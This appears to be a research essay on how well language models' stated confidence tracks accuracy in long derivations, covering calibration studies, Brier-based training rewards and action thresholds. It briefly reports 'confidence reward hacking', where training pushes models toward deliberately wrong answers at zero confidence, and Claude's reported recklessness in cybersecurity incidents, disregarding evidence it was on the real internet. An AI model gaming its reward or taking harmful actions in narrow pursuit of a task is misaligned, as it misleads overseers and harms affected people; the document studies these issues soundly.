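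A model discounts long derivations well if its confidence falls as much as its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have come fairly close, because its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, stayed comparatively low even beyond 10,000 tokens. In smaller models, ECE rose modestly beyond that length, so their confidence probably didn't fall far enough.

*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied problems with many solutions. One task is to list every subset of a set of numbers that adds up to a target. For the numbers 1 to 5 and a target of 5, the solutions are {5}, {1, 4} and {2, 3}. After giving its list, the model stated its confidence, and the researchers compared this with recall, the share of all solutions it had found.

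Models trained for long reasoning lowered their confidence as the problems got harder, while models that reasoned briefly stayed just as confident as their recall dropped. Confidence was also lower when traces were longer. When Guan and colleagues stopped the same traces at several points, further rounds of reflection raised recall and lowered confidence, whereas on SimpleQA more reasoning raised confidence.

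The difference may come from the tasks themselves. When a model searches for solutions, each new one shows that its earlier list was incomplete, so a longer search naturally lowers its confidence. But in a derivation, a model can misread a definition in the second line and write another hundred lines without reaching anything that looks wrong.

The models also lowered their confidence far too little. On a timetabling task, the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B found 10% of the solutions and had an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 77 percentage points. If it was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence must have averaged about 87%.

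Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, found a different result when they measured confidence by token probabilities. They had seven open models answer 21,500 multiple-choice questions, then measured the probability of each chosen answer after the words "So, the answer is". The estimated effect of trace length on confidence was close to zero for most models, and its direction varied from model to model.

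This doesn't mean that the models had correctly judged length to be irrelevant. For example, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had an accuracy of 63% and an ECE of 33 points. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 96%. Its AUROC was 0.502, so the probability it assigned to its final answer was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. That probability mostly reflected the fact that the model had already settled on an answer by the time it finished reasoning.

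Wording had more effect than length. In the same model, the phrase "options hmm" was associated with higher confidence and "really stuck" with lower confidence. To test whether such phrases cause the changes, Ozaki and colleagues told the models to avoid five of the phrases associated with high confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in six of the seven models. But it also fell in five of the seven when the researchers told them to use the phrases instead, so some of the improvement may have come from the new instructions themselves, not from the phrases.

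*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measured token confidence at individual steps in 300 problems. Confidence stayed almost constant from one step to the next, while calibration error, measured against whether the final answer was right, rose at later steps. The model may have failed to lower its confidence as its reasoning became less reliable. The error could also have risen because the mix of problems changed, since only problems with long chains have a tenth step, and these are probably harder. In either case, the model's confidence didn't reflect the lower accuracy of the longer chains.

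### What the signal tracks

A confidence score might measure something other than the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026) tested this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. A model first answered a question and stated its confidence. It then saw its answer, along with its reasoning if it was a reasoning model, and chose whether to give the answer to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know".

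Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well a model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and how well the same confidence separated answers the model kept from those it withdrew. Confidence predicted the model's later choice better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of four reasoning models and four sets of questions. The median difference in AUROC was 0.16. A difference of that size could mean, for example, that confidence was higher for the kept answer in 80% of pairs of kept and withdrawn answers, but higher for the right answer in only 64% of pairs of right and wrong answers.

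One objection is that even an honest estimate of correctness would predict a model's choices better than it predicts correctness. If a model keeps every answer in which it has more than 70% confidence, its confidence perfectly predicts which answers it keeps, but no honest estimate can perfectly predict which answers are correct. To address this, Kumaran used models without reasoning, whose token probabilities predict correctness fairly well, and removed the part of stated confidence that those probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the model's choices (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

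This doesn't fully answer the objection, because an honest but noisy estimate could produce the same result if the noise also influenced the later choice. Either way, a substantial part of stated confidence is unrelated to whether the answer is right. The same test is less informative for reasoning models, because the probability of their final answer predicts correctness poorly.

If a model's reasoning trace ends in a firm conclusion, the model may stand by it no matter how many steps in a long derivation could have failed. This remains a guess, because Kumaran did not vary the length of the derivations. Still, the models withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones in all 16 combinations.

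Some developers measure confidence from token probabilities throughout the trace instead of only at the end. One method, DeepConf, averages the model's confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores each trace by its lowest average, since confidence should drop during a bad stretch of reasoning. The score tends to fall as traces get longer, which looks like an adjustment for length.

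Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, found that the lower minimum confidence in longer reasoning traces is mostly an artefact of length. The lowest value in a longer series tends to be lower by chance alone. For example, the lower of two die rolls averages 2.5, while the lowest of ten averages 1.2. Averaging confidence over a long window would remove most of this effect if the fluctuations were brief, but confidence in reasoning traces drifts slowly over thousands of tokens, so the effect survives.

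The evidence came from 8,000 traces by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with 16 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing right from wrong attempts at the same problem.

| Score | MATH500 (competition problems) | GSM8K (school problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest windowed confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length alone, shorter being better | 0.715 | 0.636 |
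| Lowest windowed confidence with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Token count distinguished right attempts from wrong ones at least as well as the confidence score did, and once Mallappa removed the effect of length, the confidence score was no better than chance. This comparison could only use problems with both right and wrong attempts, which left 31 from MATH500 and 96 from GSM8K. The results also come from one small model and may not apply to larger ones. They do show that a score can fall with length without giving any information about errors beyond what length already gives.

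### Why the results seem to conflict

A model can state lower confidence in longer traces even if extra reasoning makes it more confident, because the longer traces may come from harder questions. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens on easy questions, gets 95% of them right and states 96% confidence. On hard questions it writes 10,000 tokens, gets 50% right and states 80%. Doubling the token budget on the hard questions raises accuracy to 52% and confidence to 88%. Comparing the original easy and hard traces would show lower confidence in the longer ones, while comparing the two budgets would show that more reasoning raises confidence.

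Both findings are correct. The model is less confident on hard questions than on easy ones, but not by enough, and its confidence in an answer rises the longer it works on the question. It is overconfident by one point on the easy questions, 30 on the hard ones, and 36 on the hard ones with the larger budget.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that models write long traces on many questions that need little or no explicit reasoning. The models often reached the right answer and then reasoned their way to a wrong one. A long trace can therefore mean that the question was hard, that the model checked a correct answer, or that it abandoned a correct answer, and each calls for a different change in confidence.

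Hiremath and Hiremath suggest why extra reasoning might raise confidence too much. In their account, the first few lines of a reasoning trace commit the model to a hypothesis. Later text builds on those lines, so most of it agrees with them. The growing agreement raises the model's confidence, but the answer is still right only if the first hypothesis was. If 70% of first hypotheses are right and the model never changes them, accuracy stays at 70% while confidence might climb from 75% to 95%.

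*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) provides some support for this. The researchers gave mathematical problems with pictures to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that can read images. They cut off its reasoning traces at many points and measured the probability of the answer it eventually gave. This probability grew at about the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong.

Some growth in confidence was inevitable, because the researchers tracked the answer the model ended up choosing. For example, a model that switched from A to B halfway through would show rising confidence in B. The similarity between the two curves is more informative. If the model had noticed its mistakes as it went along, its confidence should have grown more slowly on the questions it got wrong.

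But real models sometimes abandon their first hypothesis. Llama-3.1-8B could not have gone from 46% to 74% accuracy if its first hypothesis always decided the answer, and Hiremath and Hiremath accept that long reasoning sometimes breaks the commitment to it. In another experiment, reasoning made a model much more likely to give up a conclusion when new facts undermined it. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave models rules about invented objects, then added facts that supported or undermined a conclusion. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B answered correctly after 98% of the supporting facts but only 31% of the undermining ones. With reasoning, it was right about 88% of the time after either kind.

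Reasoning did not help every model in this way. GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, correctly labelled 95% of the undermining facts as weakening the conclusion, but gave the right answer after only 20% of them. It could recognise a reason for doubt without acting on it. The model was also given these facts, whereas a model that makes its own mistake in a derivation isn't told about it and may be even less likely to revise its conclusion.

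### Varying the number of required steps

The most direct way to test whether models lower their confidence in long derivations is to change how many steps a problem needs and see whether confidence changes as much as accuracy. *DERELAB* includes a version of this test. Its inheritance questions use chains of categories with made-up names. For example, every Kitylu is an Atool, every Atool is a Deraw, and Deraws normally glow. A question might then add that Deraws don't glow after all, and the model has to work out whether this affects the Kitylu. The model needs more steps when there are more links between the new fact and the object in the question.

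In five of nine models, confidence in the correct answer fell as this distance grew. The effect was strongest in Gemma-4-31B, with a modest correlation of about −0.3. GPT-5.1 showed no effect.

The models' confidence in the *correct* answer fell and their calibration got worse, so the drop doesn't show that they discounted their conclusions appropriately. Sadhu and colleagues point out that a model could still choose the right answer while becoming less sure of it. If its accuracy stays at 95% while its confidence drops from 95% to 80%, it has become underconfident. If it starts choosing wrong answers with high confidence, its confidence in the correct ones also falls, but without lowering its confidence in the answers it chooses. Telling these cases apart requires the model's accuracy and its confidence in its own answer at each distance.

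GPT-5.1's steady confidence is equally hard to judge. It was appropriate if the model's accuracy was also steady. The model got 93% to 97% of the easier inheritance questions right and 71% to 80% of the harder ones, but the harder sets differed in more than chain length.

*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) found signs that several models became more overconfident as the number of linked facts needed to answer a scientific question rose from one to four. The models could search for evidence in several rounds and had to decide when to stop. The researchers classed a model as overconfident if it stopped with too little evidence, and GPT-5 was the worst. Other models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to take more steps than they needed.

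Stopping early is a reasonable sign of misplaced confidence, and it hurt accuracy, which averaged 61.5% when models stopped too early and 73.2% when they continued longer than necessary. But a model might also stop to save effort or because it can't detect what is missing, and the models never had to state a probability. A chain of four linked facts is also very short compared with a research proof.

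These studies give little basis for predicting how the leading models of December 2026 behave. They tested older models, many of them small and some from 2024, and found large differences even between models of the same age. None of the studies compared stated confidence with accuracy on derivations of hundreds of steps.

The running-total task that Sinha and colleagues used to measure accuracy would be well suited to testing whether models lower their confidence on longer derivations, because a program can generate sums of any length and check every answer. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with 80% accuracy. If its error rate per step were constant, its accuracy would be 98% on sums of 200 numbers and 36% on sums of 10,000. If it stated 98% confidence at both lengths, it would be right about its accuracy on the shorter sums but overconfident by 62 percentage points on the longer ones.

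## How a model can be made to report and act on that doubt

Many reasoning models state confidence near 100% on almost everything, and their training does little to discourage this. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and whatever earned a high reward becomes more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a right final answer and 0 for anything else, whatever confidence the model stated.

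Suppose a model's best guess at a hard problem has a 10% chance of being right. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model learns to guess. If it also has to state its confidence, it earns the same reward whether it says 10% or 99%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore made part of the reward depend on the stated confidence.

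### Scoring the stated confidence

A scoring rule is proper if the best average score comes from stating the true probability. The Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, is one such rule. If a model has a 70% chance of being right and states a confidence of q, its average penalty is

0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)².

The last term is zero when q is 0.7 and positive otherwise, so honesty gives the lowest average penalty. That penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, about 0.27 for stating 95% and 0.25 for stating 50%.

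On its own, this penalty would make a poor reward, because a model could avoid it completely by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues pay 1 for a right answer and then subtract the Brier score. A model that has a chance p of being right, and says so, earns on average

p − p(1 − p) = p².

The expected reward is 0.49 at 70% confidence and 0.81 at 90%, compared with zero for a deliberately wrong answer. The model gets the highest reward by finding the best answer it can and reporting its confidence honestly.

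Some proper rules fail here. The logarithmic score subtracts 0.69 when a model states 50% confidence, whether or not its answer is right. An honest model with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. It would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence, which earns zero. The same is true whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking" and found that it can happen on practical sets of questions. The Brier term can also cause it if its weight exceeds the reward for a right answer. Tan and colleagues built other proper rules that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, and training with them tended to shift models in the intended direction.

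### Accuracy and calibration after training

Damani and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, in two separate experiments, one with mathematics problems and the other with questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They sometimes removed one or both paragraphs, so the model often had good reason for doubt. The table gives accuracy, followed by expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points.

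| Test | Before training | Reward for right answers only | With the Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-paragraph questions | 39.7%, ECE 53 | 63.0%, ECE 37 | 62.1%, ECE 3 |
| Mathematics | 56.1%, ECE 39 | 72.9%, ECE 26 | 72.7%, ECE 10 |
| Other subjects, after training on mathematics | 47.8%, ECE 45 | 52.5%, ECE 49 | 50.9%, ECE 25 |

The Brier term greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. Ordinary training also lowered the calibration error on mathematics, presumably because accuracy rose to match confidence that was already high, but it raised the error on other subjects. With the Brier term, the model was still badly calibrated outside mathematics. When it answered the same unfamiliar question several times, its confidence in the different answers could add up to more than 100%.

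A model can have a low ECE and still often give wrong answers higher confidence than right ones. On mathematics the model's AUROC was 0.67, so a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one only about two thirds of the time.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When the researchers told the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE on the two-paragraph questions fell from 37 to 34. The model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 9 even when they told it to skip that analysis. Weighting its answers by their stated confidence also beat a plain majority vote, whereas Althoubi found no such gain with models that had not had this training.

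Harder problems are a better guide to long derivations, and there the results are less good. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, applied the same reward to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. It got 89% of the MATH-500 competition problems right, with an ECE of 6.5 points. On the 2025 AIME, a much harder competition, it got 36% right, with an ECE of 32 points. All of the error was overconfidence, so its average confidence must have been about 95% on the first set and 68% on the second. Confidence fell by 27 points while accuracy fell by 53. The model had learned to discount for difficulty, but only about half as much as it should have. (The AIME has just 30 problems a year, so these figures are rough.)

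The new reward can also reduce accuracy. In Lee and Lee's *RL-ARC* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 59% of mathematics problems right after ordinary training but only 52% with the Brier term. By the formula p², accuracy and honesty don't conflict in the ideal case, but training may not reach it. One possible cause, according to *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), is that a right answer earns no more than a wrong one when both are given with 0% confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) instead trains confidence separately from the reasoning.

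### Confidence in the middle of a derivation

These rewards all score one number at the end, but a reader of a long derivation also wants to know where confidence should have dropped. Wang and colleagues stop a reasoning trace at several points and make the model answer immediately, several times at each point. The share of right answers measures how promising the trace was at that point. They train a probe, a small network that reads the model's internal state, to predict this share. The model then gets extra reward when the probe's confidence is higher at the promising points than at the unpromising ones.

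This cut the ECE on the 2025 AIME to 12 points, with almost the same accuracy. Part of the gain came from the probe, not the reward, since a probe on a model with ordinary training had an ECE of 19.5. Reading a model's internal state may work better than asking the model how confident it is. One reason, given in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), is that stated confidence tends to take only a handful of values. That paper trains a direct readout instead.

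The probe learns to predict how likely the model is to reach the right answer, not whether the latest step is valid. A wrong guess that the model will soon reject barely lowers the probe's target, as does a false step that happens to lead to a true conclusion.

Lee and Lee's method has the same problem, although it asks the model for separate confidence figures for its reasoning and its answer. When the answer is right, the model loses reward if the two figures differ. When the answer is wrong, the model loses reward for any confidence it reported in the reasoning. But nobody checks the reasoning. A model that used the bad rule about products to show that x = 3 solves x² − 2x = 3 would earn the full reward for 100% confidence in its argument.

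Their method did improve calibration outside mathematics. For Qwen3-8B, the ECE was 17 points, compared with 22 for the reward that Damani and colleagues used. However, the extra penalties make the rule improper. If each had a weight of 1, a model with a 70% chance of being right would maximize its expected reward by stating 58%. This may help when a model is overconfident, but a reader could no longer treat the stated number as the probability that the answer is right.

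Another approach, *CALIBER* (2026), has the model state its confidence before and after reasoning. The first figure should match how often the model succeeds on that question, and the second should match the chance that this particular answer is right. If confidence rises from 40% to 95% over a long chain of reasoning, a reader can look for whatever justified the increase.

It is still unclear which reward works best. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) adds rewards tied to chosen levels of acceptable risk, and found that with these in place, dropping the Brier term made little difference or even helped. Every method of this kind requires knowing which answers were right. These experiments used questions with known answers, but for research proofs, experts or a proof assistant would have to supply that information.

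### What a useful report contains

A single probability tells readers how much to worry about a long derivation but not where to look. A useful report also lists which steps somebody checked and how, which outside results the argument depends on, and where its weakest step is. Here is an invented example for a 40-step proof:

> A program compared the formula in step 12 with direct calculation for every whole number up to 500 and found no differences. The model that wrote the proof reread the other steps and found no errors. Step 20 uses a theorem from a recent preprint, whose proof the model did not check. The weakest step is 31, which changes the order of the terms in an infinite sum even though some of them are negative. The conclusion has about an 85% chance of being true.

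Reordering a sum like that can change its total, so a specialist would immediately know what to examine. The report also distinguishes a program's check from the author's own rereading, which is a much weaker check.

The 85% might come from a 12% risk in step 31, a 5% risk in the preprint and a 10% risk in everything else. If these risks are independent, the proof has a 75% chance of being sound. If the conclusion has a 40% chance of being true even when the proof is flawed, its overall chance of being true is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 85%. Grouping the risks avoids the multiple-stage fallacy, which would be hard to avoid if the model gave each of 40 steps its own cautious probability.

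The breakdown also shows which check would help most. Confirming step 31 would raise the conclusion's probability to 91%, compared with about 88% for confirming the preprint.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one, and no answer above both. In its example of a hard competition problem, a flawed solution that names a doubtful assumption has only "minor issues", while a confident wrong solution is a violation. It also tells models to avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them, so anyone who wants an overall probability needs to request one. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the document in August 2026 and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

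### The threshold for acting

How sure someone has to be before acting depends on what they could gain and lose. Suppose acting on a conclusion gains 1 if it is true and loses 20 if it is false, compared with doing nothing. If the conclusion has a chance p of being true, acting gains on average

p − 20 × (1 − p),

which is positive only when p is above 20/21, or about 95%. At 90%, acting loses 1.1 on average, even though the conclusion is very probably true. If every step of a derivation has a 1% error rate and any error makes the conclusion false, a derivation of more than four steps is already too long to act on.

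Checking can change the decision. Suppose a check always passes a true conclusion and exposes a false one 60% of the time. A conclusion that starts with a 90% chance of being true has a 95.7% chance after passing, just over the threshold. Checking first and acting only after a pass is worth 0.1 on average, so the check is worthwhile if the resources it uses are worth less than that. If the check exposes 91% of false conclusions, checking first is worth about 0.7.

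Reducing the possible loss helps too. If the action is easy to undo, so that the loss from a mistake is 2 instead of 20, the threshold drops to 67%. The *Model Spec* tells models to minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and suggests backups and trial runs. In one example, a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails, and it offers to archive them instead.

Training can use the same arithmetic. Tan and colleagues describe a quiz, proposed by Kalai and colleagues, that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining, and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above t. When t is 20/21, the penalty is 20 points. Combining the quizzes for every possible t, with suitable weights, gives the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Readers with very different stakes can therefore use the same honest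 probability, each applying their own threshold.

When Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving Claude, it found that the model tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. It also found recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. A model that is 90% sure it is in a simulation should still behave as if everything is real if the harm from being wrong is 20 times the benefit.

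### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

The constitution that Anthropic released for Claude in January 2026 lets Claude explore unconventional conclusions but asks for a strong default towards conventional behaviour when it acts. If Claude's reasoning seriously conflicts with values most people share, Claude should take this as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing each step seems. The constitution also sets a few absolute limits. Claude may find an argument for crossing one of them interesting, but it should still refuse, even if it came up with the argument itself.

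This treats a shocking conclusion as evidence against the derivation, much as a surprising theorem is evidence against its proof. It makes sense if bad arguments for harmful actions are much more common than good ones. The absolute limits go further, because they apply no matter how probable the conclusion is. A fixed rule will occasionally be wrong, but a model can't argue itself out of following it by overestimating its own reliability.

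The nearest counterpart in OpenAI's *Model Spec* is mainly about authority. The document ranks instructions by their source, with OpenAI's own basic rules at the top. A model "should not allow lower-level content (including its own previous messages)" to affect how it interprets higher-level rules, explicitly including moral and logical arguments. A long derivation that ends in "so this rule doesn't apply here" should therefore have no effect, even if it is sound. For actions the rules do permit, the protection comes from the passages on side effects and on staying within the scope the user agreed to.

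### Arguments that nobody can refute

The blogger Scott Alexander defends a similar policy for people in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit his theories about planets, and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which also seemed obviously correct to him, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. This ended when he read other cranks, who were almost as persuasive but contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and should trust the professors, even when he had no answer to a particular argument.

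This follows from the odds rule for convincing proofs. If false claims get convincing arguments as often as true ones, hearing a convincing argument shouldn't change the odds that a claim is true. The policy also protects people from anyone who can out-argue them. That matters for a model because it talks to millions of strangers, and some of them will keep trying until they find an argument that works.

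Someone who always follows this policy, however, can never learn from a sound argument for a surprising conclusion. Alexander accepts this. He limits the policy to fields he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments, and he is glad that some people don't follow it, because only they can discover that "something basic and unquestionable is wrong". A reader who ignored every claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have been right for more than 160 years but wrong about Alpöge's.

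That case was different because people could check the proof without judging how convincing it was. If a good check exists and the conclusion matters, the sensible response to a surprising argument is to withhold belief and run the check, since merely lowering confidence in the conclusion would not show whether it is true. Depending on the argument, the check could be a Lean proof, a search for counterexamples, a numerical test or a small reversible trial.

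A lasting discount makes more sense when no such check is available, as with many arguments about ethics, politics or the distant past. To estimate how large it should be, one can adapt the way Alexander escaped Velikovsky's arguments and ask a model for an equally long argument for the opposite conclusion. If that argument is just as convincing, neither should change anyone's mind much. If the model makes a serious attempt and the result is clearly worse, the original argument deserves more confidence, though perhaps still not the 95% needed to act on it.
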